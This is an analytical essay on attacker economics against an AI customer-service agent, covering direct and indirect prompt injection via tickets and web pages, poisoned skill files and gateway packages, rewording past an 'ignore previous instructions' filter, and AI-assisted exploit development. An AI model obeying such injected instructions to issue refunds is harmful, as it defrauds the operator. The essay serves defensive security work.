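# How attackers choose among the interfaces of an AI system, and where they go when one is hardened

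## The interfaces of an AI system and the three claims of the argument

The path-of-least-resistance argument in computer security, which is older than language models, is about how attackers get into a system and what its defenders should test. Most current AI systems have a language model at the centre, a program that learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model is surrounded by ordinary software: a chat window, databases, connections to the web and to payment services, and a store of passwords. An attacker can try any of these. The argument combines three claims that need different evidence: attackers take the easiest way in, they switch to another when the defender closes that one, and testers should therefore look hard at the ways in that nobody has been guarding. A reader could accept the first claim and reject the second.

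### A customer-service agent and its interfaces

Our example is an imaginary company that sells household goods online, and any figures about it are also made up. The company runs a customer-service agent, which is a language model with tools attached that can plan and take actions as well as produce text. Customers talk to the agent in a chat box. To answer them, it reads support tickets and pages on the open web, such as a courier's tracking page. It also loads skill files, which are packaged instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task, such as handling a warranty claim. Every request to the model passes through a gateway, an open-source package that outsiders maintain and that holds the company's key to the model provider. The agent can issue refunds, which gives fraudsters a reason to attack it.

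An *interface* is any point where input, code, data or credentials from outside can affect the system. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) calls each one an entry point and the whole set the attack surface. An *integration point* is a place where the AI system connects to another system, here the ticket database, the browser and the payment tool. The *supply chain* is everything the company depends on but did not make: the gateway, the model, any downloaded skill files and the vendors behind them. These categories overlap. For example, a downloaded skill file is part of the supply chain and also an interface, because its author can change what the agent does.

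For an attacker, two facts about an interface matter most: who can write to it, and what a successful attack through it can reach.

| Interface | Who can write to it | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chat box | Any customer, or anyone posing as one | That conversation, and refunds up to the agent's limit |
| Support tickets | Anyone who can file a ticket | Every later session in which the agent reads the ticket |
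| Web pages | The page's owner, and anyone who can post on it | Every session in which the agent opens the page |
| Skill files | The author, and anyone who takes over the author's account | Every task of that kind; the machine itself if the skill carries code |
| Gateway package | Its maintainers, and anyone who takes over their accounts | All traffic to the model, and the provider key |
| Staff accounts | Employees, and anyone who has their passwords | The agent's settings and tools |

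Which interface is the weak point depends on who is attacking and what they want. Anyone can use the chat box, but it gives them limited reach. A change to the gateway affects everything, though very few people can make one.

The parties who can influence an agent also differ in how much trust they deserve. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts them into six classes: the agent's developer, the operator who deploys it, the user, other agents, suppliers of outside components, and the "environment", meaning the sources of the pages and documents the agent reads. The environment deserves the least trust, but most agents treat text from it as authoritative, and Chu traces a family of attacks to this.

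How far an attack spreads depends on what the agent can do once misled. Agents often hold access tokens for mail, payment and cloud services, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents. The damage a malicious ticket can do therefore depends much more on the refund tool than on the ticket software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that each addition to an agent multiplies the attack surface rather than adding to it. This is best read loosely, but additions can compound one another. A web page can plant a false note in the agent's memory, the note can affect how the agent handles a ticket next week, and the ticket can end in a refund. Without memory, the same injection would have affected only one session. *VeriGrey* (2026), which presents a method for testing agents, lists much the same surfaces, adds tool servers (services that offer tools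 to an agent over a standard connection such as the Model Context Protocol, or MCP), and warns that more may appear as designs change.

### Prompt injection and how to count it

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the conversation. For example, a customer tells the company's agent that a supervisor has already approved his refund and that it must skip the usual check. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in content that the agent reads while doing a task for someone else. The customer could put the same false approval in a ticket, which the agent reads when an employee asks for a summary of the day's complaints. The programmer Simon Willison describes a similar case in his summary of lessons from Microsoft's AI red team (a red team attacks a system on behalf of its owner), in which a scammer emails hidden instructions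 to someone whose AI assistant summarises the inbox. Indirect injection works because the model receives the employee's request and the ticket as one run of text, with no reliable way to tell which part is an instruction and which is only material to read.

Researchers usually report the results of such attacks as an attack success rate, which has at least two meanings. The attempt-level rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the scenario-level rate is the share of test scenarios broken at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that yields both rates. Participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, but broke 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35.1%.

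Repetition explains most of the gap. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes a 98% chance over 392 attempts. They object to studies that compare a one-shot success rate for one attack with a best-of-many rate for another, and liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

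Participants made roughly 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario. If every scenario had been equally hard and drawn equal effort, then by the formula a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would have broken around 80% of them. Participants broke 35%, so the successes were probably concentrated in a minority of easier scenarios, though uneven effort may explain part of the gap. An average over interfaces can hide the same kind of concentration, and an attacker with time to look around can find the interfaces that are weaker than average.

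### Three claims

1. **Static.** Attackers choose the cheapest adequate route.
2. **Dynamic.** Hardening one route moves attacks to other routes.
3. **Practical.** Testing effort should follow the attacker's options and not the defender's habits.

*Hardening* here means any change that makes an attack through a given interface costlier or less likely to succeed.

The static claim is an old one. A textbook chapter, InformIT's *Is There a Security Problem in Computing?*, illustrates it with a burglar who ignores a thick metal door because a window is easier, and derives a "Principle of Easiest Penetration". The principle is weaker than its name. Under it, defenders should expect an intruder to use any available means, which is a rule for planning and not a prediction that he will use the easiest. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which argues for combining AI red teaming with the older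 kind, makes a stronger claim, that attackers ignore the line between AI and other software and "exploit the weakest link in a system". Google's red team, in a post for Google Cloud, says more cautiously that the path of least resistance is sometimes an attack on the AI and sometimes a traditional exploit. The static claim also fits one of the Microsoft lessons in Willison's summary, that plainly worded prompts have mattered more against language-model systems than gradient-based attacks, which compute a damaging input from the model's internal mathematics. All of this is useful judgement from practitioners, but it is not a count of what attackers chose when they had a choice.

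For the static claim to be true, an attacker must have at least two routes to the same harm, must know about them, and must have some idea of how hard each would be. A route is adequate only if it lets the attacker do the harm he intends. A web page may be very easy to write to, but if the agent cannot issue refunds while it is browsing, the page is no use to a refund fraudster. Difficulty also varies with the attacker, so the company's weakest link depends on who is attacking. Someone who writes persuasive English but no code finds the chat box easy to use and the gateway out of reach, while a criminal who already holds a maintainer's stolen password can use the gateway with almost no effort.

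Some attackers do not fit the argument, because difficulty is part of what attracts them. The longer text of *Is There a Security Problem in Computing?* mentions people who go after police and defence computers, perhaps because those are supposed to be well protected and a break-in shows off skill.

The dynamic claim can be false even when the static claim is true, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a fraudster values a successful refund at $100. An attack costs him $20 of effort through the chat box and $60 through a ticket, so he uses the chat box. When the company hardens the chat box, the cost there rises to $150, and he switches to tickets because $60 is still less than $100. Both claims hold in this case. Now suppose the ticket attack costs $130 from the start. He still begins with the chat box, so the static claim holds. But after the hardening, both attacks cost more than the refund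 is worth to him, so he gives up instead of switching to tickets, and the dynamic claim fails.

An attacker will move to the next-best route only if it is still worth using, the attacker has the skill to use it, and the hardening did not make it harder too. The last condition fails more often than one might think. If the company requires a human to approve every refund, refund fraud becomes harder through the chat box, the tickets and the web pages. The attacker may also target another shop instead. The company cannot easily tell whether the attacker has done this or given up, though the other shop can.

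The textbook contains material for both sides. It rightly says only that strengthening one part of a system may make another "more appealing to intruders". It also says that an attacker needs method, opportunity and motive, and that if any one of these is missing, "the attack will not occur", which leaves room for attackers who stop. Its history of bank robbery is consistent with either outcome. Alarms, cameras and faster police made robbery a poor way to earn a living, so there are now usually easier ways to make money, but the chapter doesn't say whether would-be robbers took up other crimes or took jobs.

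Chu offers what looks like a proof of the dynamic claim, but it shows only that an uninspected layer remains open to attack, not that attackers will move to it. The survey divides an agent into seven layers, among them memory, tool use and the "ecosystem" of outside packages, and defines them so that attacks on different layers take non-overlapping forms. A defence that inspects only one layer therefore has no better than baseline odds of detecting an attack whose payload sits entirely in another. A filter on chat messages, for example, will not detect a poisoned gateway. This result is sound, though it follows almost directly from how Chu defined the layers. Chu then adds that a rational adversary will route the payload through whichever layer has no control, which the proof does not establish. A fraudster whom the company has shut out of the chat box may have neither the means nor the wish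 to compromise an open-source package for a $100 refund.

The practical claim concerns defenders, and there is decent evidence that researchers, at least, choose what to test out of habit. Shahriar and colleagues sorted 74 papers on attacks against agents by entry point. The conversational input, meaning the user's query and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), accounted for 56.8% of the attacks. They think this "likely reflects methodological convenience", since a researcher can test a chat box without building tools, memory or a second agent. Of 25 papers that measure vulnerabilities, 14 cover tool responses, nine cover user queries, one covers persistent memory and none covers messages between agents. These are academic papers, and a company's red team may spread its effort differently. Concentrating on the chat box may also be reasonable if that is where most attackers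 go.

The practical claim holds only if testers can estimate an attacker's options better than they would by habit, the neglected interfaces reach something worth taking, and the company can act on what the tests find. It does not imply testing every interface equally, since some may have been neglected because they are hard to attack. It also does not depend on the dynamic claim. If ticket injection is the easiest way to get a fraudulent refund today, the company should test tickets today, whether or not hardening the chat box would drive attackers to them. The dynamic claim would add a reason to test the other routes again after each repair. The textbook also recommends a fresh analysis whenever the system or its security changes.

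### Changing the interface and improving the attack

When a defence stops working, attackers have often improved their attack on the same interface rather than moved to another. Suppose the company installs a filter that blocks tickets containing phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A fraudster who rewords his ticket until it passes the filter is still attacking the same interface. One who gives up on tickets and publishes a useful-looking skill file with a hidden refund instruction has changed interface, and the dynamic claim describes only this second case. The company should also respond differently to each. Rewording calls for a better ticket filter and for tests by an *adaptive attacker*, who revises the attack after seeing how the defence responds. A move to skill files calls for examining those files, which the ticket filter never checks.

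Much of the most striking evidence in AI security is about attackers rewording their attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. In their own competition, each scenario had a single injection point. Participants could switch between scenarios and models and rewrite the malicious text as often as they liked, but they could not place it elsewhere in the system. Against several models, successes rose more steeply somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and the researchers suggest that participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. A competition built this way can show how quickly attackers improve at one interface, but not whether they would have moved to another if they could.

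## How attackers compare routes

An attacker with several ways into a system has to compare them in some common unit, and for a thief the natural one is money spent per successful attack. Suppose that preparing a route costs a fixed sum *F*, that each attempt costs a further *c*, and that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. After *n* attempts the attacker has spent *F* + *cn* and can expect *np* successes. Dividing the first by the second gives the *cost per success*:

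*F*/(*np*) + *c*/*p*

The fixed sum pays for whatever the attacker needs before the first attempt, such as a stolen account or an *exploit*, which is code or text that takes advantage of a particular flaw. The first term shrinks as the attack grows, because more successes share the fixed sum, while the second term stays constant. For example, if an attempt costs $2 and works one time in 200, the attacker spends an average of $400 on attempts per success. A defender who halves *p* therefore doubles the second term at every scale, while doubling *F* adds little to the cost per success for an attacker planning a hundred thousand attempts.

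### Three routes to the same refund

Suppose a fraudster could get $100 refunds out of the household-goods company in three ways. He could hide instructions on a web page that the agent reads, a route the company has already hardened. He could put the instructions in support tickets. Or he could slip malicious code into the gateway package, and each run of that code would count as one attempt. All the figures are invented.

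| Route | *F* | *c* | *p* | Cost per refund at 1,000 attempts | Cost per refund at 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened web page | $2,000 | $2 | 0.5% | $800 | $404 |
| Ticket text | $1,000 | $2 | 5% | $60 | about $40 |
| Poisoned package | $20,000 | $0.10 | 2% | $1,005 | $15 |

At 1,000 attempts, the ticket is the only route that costs less per refund than the refund is worth. At 100,000 attempts, the package is the cheapest because its large fixed cost is spread over 2,000 refunds. The two routes break even at 28,000 attempts, where each costs about $41 per refund. So even among attackers with identical skills, the cheapest route depends on how many attempts each plans to make. The web page is unprofitable for refund fraud at any scale, since its second term alone is $400.

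An attacker wants the largest gap between the value of a success and its cost, and for a small operation tickets provide it. For a large operation making 100,000 attempts, the package earns more on each refund, $85 compared with about $60 for tickets, but tickets produce 5,000 refunds and the package 2,000. A fraudster who could make that many attempts either way would therefore make more in total through tickets, about $299,000 compared with $170,000, although each refund costs him more.

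The package is the better route when successes are scarce and attempts are plentiful. If the fraudster's bank accounts can receive only a certain number of refunds, the routes should be compared at that number, and the package becomes cheaper at about 543 refunds. The package is also better if he cannot make enough attempts through tickets. The company would surely notice 100,000 strange tickets, whereas a poisoned package can run at many unconnected companies.

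The risk of getting caught is also a cost. If each ticket carries a 0.1% chance that the police trace the fraudster, and he estimates that being traced would cost him $2,000, the risk adds an average of $2 to the cost of each attempt. At 1,000 attempts, his cost per refund rises from $60 to $100 and the fraud stops paying.

### Why attackers keep old exploits

Money already spent on a route does not affect the choice of what to do next, which makes attackers slower to switch than the table suggests. If a new route cost $1,000 to prepare, the same as tickets, but only $30 per refund instead of $40, a newcomer would choose it. A fraudster who has already paid for his ticket attack would have to spend another $1,000 to save $10 per refund, so he should switch only if he expects to collect more than 100 further refunds.

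Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turned this kind of inertia into a theory of how criminals choose among software flaws. Their subject is the mass attacker, who goes after large numbers of low-value machines, and they set aside the specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets. In their model a share *θ* of *N* machines has the flaw that the attacker is exploiting. Owners gradually install patches, at a rate *λ*, so that after time *t* only *Nθe*^(−*λt*) machines are still vulnerable. Keeping an old exploit in service costs very little and writing a new one costs a lot, so the attacker does best to wait until the income from the old one has fallen far enough. Their solution for the waiting time is

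*T*\* = (1/*δ*) · log[*C*/*r* − *δM*/(*λ* + *δ*)]

where *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* the revenue from one machine, *M* the number of machines that the new exploit would add, and *δ* the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The wait is longer when the exploit is expensive and shorter when it opens up many new machines. If the new flaw sits in the same version of the same program as the old one, *M* is zero, and the attacker would be paying a second time to reach machines he can already reach.

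This implies that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones. Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions using the security firm Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers. Their dataset holds 2,324,500 observations, each pairing one attack with a later attack on similar machines.

The data mostly supported the first prediction. Repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind of pair in every category of software. Pairs that hit two different flaws in the same version were predicted to be the rarest. They were for browser plugins, but the order was unclear for server software. Internet Explorer went against the prediction because of a single pair of flaws in version 7, where the exploit for one was a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other. An attacker has no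 reason to forgo a second exploit that takes almost no extra work, so the exception fits the theory, although the researchers explained it only after finding it.

The evidence for the second prediction is less direct. The model implies that attackers can recover the cost of an easy exploit from fewer machines, so pairs in which the later flaw is easy to exploit should involve fewer attacked machines, and they did. But the regressions that show this explain only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

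For roughly 800 days after a first attack, a similar machine was more likely to be attacked with the same exploit again than through a different flaw. At 1,000 days, about 20% of attacks still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, a 2015 paper by Allodi and Massacci on the same Symantec records, had also measured how long it took for any attack on a different flaw to appear. The median was 117 days for server software, 214 for Internet Explorer and 454 for plugins. Together, these results suggest that attackers add a new exploit within months but keep relying on the old one for years.

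Symantec recorded attacks but not who sent them, and Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that something other than work aversion could have produced the pattern. Only a few people may be able to write reliable exploits, or criminals may have trouble buying the parts they need. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the competitive underground markets, where many sellers offer exploits, but the data don't rule out either. The records are also old, and those in the 2015 paper run from July 2009 to July 2012.

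How far this applies to AI systems depends on how much work or money a new attack requires up front. Taking over a gateway package may require months of patience or an expensive stolen account, and an attacker who succeeds will probably use the package until it stops working. Rewording a malicious ticket takes minutes, and when a new attack takes so little work, the model gives no reason to expect a delay of two years, or even two days.

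Allodi and colleagues conclude, unusually, that defenders may spend their money better by blocking the one exploit in circulation than by updating the whole program. A similar strategy follows from the iterated weakest-link model, in which a defender keeps fixing whichever flaw attackers are currently using. The customer-service company would do the equivalent by blocking the one ticket wording that fraudsters are using this month. This makes sense only if attackers need a lot of money or effort to replace what was blocked, and they can reword a ticket easily.

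### The objection from scale

Everything so far assumes that an attacker is already examining the company's interfaces, but most weak points are ones no attacker ever examines. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) starts by observing that most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, which is odd if security is only as good as its weakest link, since nearly everyone has a weak link somewhere. Their explanation is that someone who attacks in bulk must make a profit on average, counting failures as well as successes. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

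They argue that an attacker of this kind faces a "sum-of-effort" defence, in which his return depends on how well the whole population protects itself. One careless person does little to improve that return, because the attacker has no easy way to identify that person.

In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (*Communications of the ACM*), Herley raises the same objection to the textbook "principle of easiest penetration". Even on his generous assumption of two million cybercriminals, the two billion people online would outnumber them a thousand to one, so they cannot each face a persistent attacker who tries every way in. An attack for money happens only if the expected gain exceeds the cost, including the cost of finding the victim and turning access into cash.

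Herley divides attacks into two kinds. An attack is *scalable* if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, as with spam or a computer worm. All other attacks take some effort for each target, so their cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. Examples are guessing a password from someone's favourite sports team and sending a phishing email based on research about its recipient. Scalable attacks can reach everybody, but they come in only a few types and are easy to notice. Non-scalable attacks are harder to notice, but the attacker needs a low-cost way to pick out good victims.

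Targets worth attacking are hard to pick out. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, he must find outward signs that are about 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest. For comparison, Herley cites figures for screening mammograms, which, after decades of work and millions of examples, flag women with cancer about 14.5 times as often as healthy women. An attacker who must be much more selective than that will pass over most of the people he could have robbed.

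The cost-per-success formula gives the same result. The invented 5% success rate for tickets assumes the fraudster already knows that the company's agent is vulnerable. Suppose instead that only one online shop in 100 has a vulnerable agent, and the fraudster, who can't tell which, spreads his 1,000 tickets over shops at random. His success rate falls to 0.05% and his cost per refund rises from $60 to $6,000. At that cost nobody would attack, even though each vulnerable shop is as easy to rob as before.

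Thieves also have to collect the money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves depend on money mules, people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. A mule can be used only once or twice. Herley therefore argues that the supply of mules limits password theft, while passwords themselves are easy to steal in bulk. He also cites an estimate that a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million. For refund fraud, *V* is what the fraudster keeps after all this, which may be much less than $100.

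The objection refutes the idea that attackers will find and use every neglected interface, so neglect alone does not show that an interface is in danger. A tester who reports that an obscure tool server accepts malicious input has shown that an attack is possible, but not that anyone would make money from it. Herley would say that no one would for most such flaws on most systems. The evidence for this is indirect, since it consists mainly of harm that did not happen, and it comes from ordinary internet users. It may apply less well to companies whose AI agents can pay out money, because they are far fewer than the two billion internet users and each is worth more to a thief.

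The objection doesn't apply to an attacker who has already chosen a target. Herley accepts that the older picture, in which one determined attacker tries everything, fits some targets but not all. He argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that attacks needing individual effort make sense when value is visible and concentrated, so that a few targets are clearly much richer than the rest. A shop that advertises instant refunds from its AI agent makes part of its value visible to anyone who opens its home page.

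The calculation is also different for such an attacker. Suppose someone wants the company's customer database, expects to sell it for $50,000, and will stop once he has it. He needs one success, which takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so his expected cost is *F* + *c*/*p*. If the invented figures for refunds also hold for the database, that comes to $1,040 through tickets, $2,400 through the hardened web page and $20,005 through the package. Hardening the web page ruled it out for the refund fraudster, but the database thief would still profit from any of the three routes. He has good reason to try the next cheapest route if his first choice fails, so the weakest-link picture fits him well.

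### What cheap automated search changes

Herley's argument depends on how much effort each target takes, and AI systems may be reducing that effort. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models will let criminals tailor attacks to each victim, instead of having to use whatever works on the most people. They add that a model could look for thousands of easy bugs in products with only thousands of users each, whereas a human expert looks for one difficult bug in a product with millions of users because only a large market justifies the work. They concede that some of the attacks they demonstrate are still too expensive to use widely.

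In the refund example, whether the fraud is profitable depends on the cost of testing a shop. Suppose one shop in 100 is vulnerable, and the fraudster can check reliably whether a shop's agent obeys instructions in tickets. If each check takes $50 of a skilled person's time, finding a vulnerable shop costs $5,000. Spread over the 50 refunds he then collects, this adds $100 to the cost of each, and at a total of $160 per refund the fraud loses money. If an AI agent does the same check for $5, the search adds only $10 per refund, and at a total of $70 the fraud is profitable. The shop is no more vulnerable than before, but it used to be safe because finding it cost too much.

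Published costs for automated search are still scarce, and most come from the AI company Anthropic. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a model that they consider strikingly capable at security work. Anthropic ran it a thousand times over the code of OpenBSD, an operating system, for a total of under $20,000. The runs found one critical vulnerability and several dozen lesser ones. The run that found the critical flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic pointed out that this figure is meaningful only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. For an attacker who wanted only that flaw, the cost of a success is closer to the full $20,000 than to the $50 spent on one attempt.

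An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit for it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compared results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, treats finding flaws and developing exploits as separate abilities, and judges that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of exploits and join these into complete attacks. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model built working exploits from 8 of 18 security patches for the Firefox browser. Anthropic estimated that a set of Windows exploits had cost about $15,700 in usage fees, or roughly $2,000 each.

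These results bear on *C*, the cost of a new exploit in the work-averse model. Allodi and colleagues treat the all-powerful attacker of traditional security theory, who exploits everything he can, as the special case in which that cost goes to zero. At $2,000, the cost is still above zero. Herley quotes an old market price of $100 to $180 for a thousand hijacked computers, at which a $2,000 exploit would pay for itself after between 11,000 and 20,000 machines. Even that estimate is generous, because the Windows exploits only give more control to someone who is already inside the machine. A mass attacker would still have to choose carefully which flaws to invest in. But he would probably replace his exploits sooner than attackers did in the Symantec records, so a delay of 800 days is a poor guide to what he will do now.

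Cheaper exploits would also make expensive routes attractive at a smaller scale. If AI assistance cut the hypothetical fixed cost of the poisoned package from $20,000 to $2,000 and changed nothing else, the package would break even with tickets at about 2,300 attempts instead of 28,000. Nobody has shown a saving of that size for a real package attack, and much of the cost may come from winning a maintainer's trust or stealing an account, where skill at reading code helps little.

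There is some dispute about whether the whole search for flaws has become cheap or only its last step. The security firm AISLE isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to small open models, which anyone can download and run. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models detected the main FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). AISLE sells a system for finding vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in showing that the choice of model matters less than the system around it. A larger problem is that the models were given the relevant code, whereas an attacker facing an entire operating system does not know where to look. As in Herley's mammogram problem, a model that flagged every tenth function would produce too many false leads to be useful. Estimating the cost of search with a small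 model therefore requires its false-alarm rate across the whole codebase as well as its detection rate on the famous bugs.

Attackers' choices also depend on which models they can access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so criminals could not simply pay to use it. That protection may be temporary, since Axios reports that some open-source models already find bugs at a similar level. Defenders can run the same searches on their own code, with the advantage of knowing which systems they own. Whether they gain as much as attackers depends partly on how quickly they can install patches, which often requires testing and downtime.

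Even AI less advanced than Mythos can make it easier for criminals to search for a way in. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking, financially motivated attacker who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker looked for management ports that owners had left open to the internet and logged in with weak passwords where no second login step was required. AWS saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls themselves. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* quotes Amazon as saying that when the attacker met stronger defences, they "simply moved on to softer targets".

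This behavior fits the scale argument about mass attackers, except that Herley expected most careless owners to escape because nobody would find them, and here one person of limited skill found more than 600 in under six weeks. AWS credits AI with making that possible. It may be right, but criminals were scanning for open ports and trying common passwords long before language models existed, and there is no record of what this attacker would have managed without AI. The published account also does not include how much money he made. Easier searching helps a thief find victims and, with luck, get in, but it helps much less with finding a money mule afterward.

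## What hardening one route does to the others

How much a defender gains by hardening one route depends on how good the attacker's other routes are. Comparing the routes at a single moment, as in the refund example, doesn't show this gain, because the attacker chooses again after every repair.

### The iterated weakest-link model

Böhme and Moore (2010) describe a model of these repeated choices in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, a short article based on their workshop paper of 2009. They had card fraud in mind, but the model is general. A defender owns an asset worth *a* and faces *n* threats, which correspond to routes here. A successful attack by any route takes the same share *z* of the asset, so the loot is always *za*. The routes differ only in what they cost the attacker. Ranked from cheapest to most expensive, the *i*th route has an expected cost of

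*x*ᵢ = *x*₁ + (*i* − 1)Δ*x*

Each round then goes as follows.

1. The defender decides which routes to close and pays for the defences.
2. The attacker finds the cheapest route that is still open.
3. If that route costs him no more than *za*, he uses it and the defender loses *za*. Otherwise he stays away.
4. The defender sees which route he used and can close it in the next round.

In their example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, an asset worth 1,000 earns 50 per round, and a successful attack yields 25 in loot. There are 25 routes. The cheapest costs the attacker 15, and each one after it costs 1 more. Each defence costs 1, and every pair of defences adds 0.1 because defences can interfere with one another.

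A defender who knows all this should buy eleven defences. They close the routes that cost between 15 and 25, and the attacks stop because the twelfth route costs 26, which is more than the loot is worth. The defender keeps 33.5, which is 50 less the 16.5 spent on defences. A defender who buys nothing is attacked every round and keeps 25. The other three returns in the table below are calculated from Böhme and Moore's formula.

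| Defences bought | Cost of cheapest open route | Attacker's profit | Defender's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 1 | 16 | 9 | 24 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 19 |
| 10 | 25 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 26 | no attack | 33.5 |

Each of the first ten defences moves the attacker to a slightly more expensive route, and the defender still loses 25. By then the defender has spent 14.5 and has only raised the attacker's costs. The eleventh defence raises the return by 23. Anyone who assessed the programme after the tenth would conclude that the security spending was wasted.

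By the same arithmetic, a defender is sometimes better off putting up with attacks than buying defences. If the loot were 32, the defender would have to close 18 routes at a cost of 33.3, which is more than an attack would cost it.

### Learning the order from attacks

A company knows the price of a filter much better than it knows what an attack costs a criminal. Böhme and Moore therefore let the true cost of each route vary around its expected cost, with a standard deviation of *σ*. Only the attacker knows the true costs. If the errors are independent, at *σ* = 4 two routes the defender ranks five places apart are in the wrong order almost one time in five.

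They compare a defender who must choose all the defences at the start with an adaptive one who can add more after each attack.

| *σ* | Single choice: defences | Single choice: rounds with an attack | Adaptive: defences at the start | Adaptive: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

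When there is a little uncertainty, a defender who can choose only once adds one extra defence as a safety margin. At *σ* = 4 that defender gives up, because even a long list of defences would probably miss a cheap route, and the attacker needs only one. The adaptive defender starts with seven defences, waits to see where the attacks come, and closes those routes, accepting an occasional loss in order to learn which routes the attacker uses.

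Adapting defenses over time can give a better return on security spending than choosing them once, even though it allows more attacks. At *σ* = 1, the adaptive defender is attacked in 6.1% of rounds, compared with 2.4% for the defender who chooses once, but the net saving is 52.8% of the amount spent on security rather than 31.2%. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are "unavoidable side-effects of smart defense strategies".

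The strategy works only if the defender can survive the loss, discover which route the attacker used, and close it. The household-goods company could accept a few fraudulent refunds in order to learn where it is vulnerable, but it could not accept the theft of its whole customer database. Even with refunds, it might notice the missing money without knowing whether the instruction came from a ticket or a web page. Böhme and Moore find that when defences require a large initial investment, the adaptive defender should buy more of them in advance at moderate uncertainty. They also point out that the model counts only the defender's own losses. It therefore leaves out the harm to customers whose data leaks while the company is learning.

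A company could also learn from attacks on others. Woods and Simpson (2018) extended the model to insurers that share information from claims. One strategy they examined is to keep the insured companies' defences different from one another, which presumably lets the companies learn more from each other's losses.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The defender in Böhme and Moore's model buys every defence that pays for itself. But most security teams have a fixed budget, and most of what they buy makes a route less attractive without closing it. Suppose three interfaces are worth 8, 4 and 1 to the attacker, each unit of spending halves the value of one of them, and the defender has three units to spend.

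Suppose three interfaces are worth 8, 4 and 1 to an attacker, and the defender has three units of hardening, each of which halves the value of the interface it is applied to. Applying all three to the first interface reduces its value to 1, but the attacker then uses the second, which is still worth 4. Applying one unit to each leaves 4, 2 and 0.5, so the attacker still gets 4. The best division is two units on the first and one on the second, which leaves 2, 2 and 1 and limits the attacker to 2.

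The general rule is to lower the attacker's best remaining option until it equals the next best, and then to lower the two together until they meet the third. If spending *s*ᵢ leaves interface *i* worth *v*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ), the defender with a budget *B* chooses the amounts so as to

minimise the largest *v*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ), subject to Σ*s*ᵢ = *B*

When money can be divided finely, every interface that receives any ends up worth the same amount, *V*, and interfaces that started below *V* receive none. In the example, an interface worth *v* needs log₂(*v*/*V*) units to reach *V*. With three units to spend, log₂(8/*V*) + log₂(4/*V*) = 3, so *V* is 2. The third interface rightly gets no money, even though it is unguarded, because the attacker has two better options.

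Progress under this rule is uneven, and it slows as more interfaces tie for the best option. The first unit reduces the best option from 8 to 4. The second does not lower it, because one of the two leading interfaces is still worth 4. The third lowers it to 2. Getting from 2 to 1 takes two more units, and getting from 1 to 0.5 takes three more, because by then all three interfaces are tied.

The rule has a close relative in the game theory of guards and patrols. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, looked for ways to assign scarce guards to very large numbers of targets, such as air marshals to flights. Their attacker watches the defences before he chooses. The defender guards each target *t* with probability *c*ₜ, so the attacker expects

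*c*ₜ × (payoff if guarded) + (1 − *c*ₜ) × (payoff if unguarded)

Kiekintveld and colleagues use "attack set" for the targets that give the attacker the highest expected payoff. Guarding targets outside this set more heavily doesn't reduce the attacker's best payoff. If the set contains several targets, neither does guarding only one of them more heavily.

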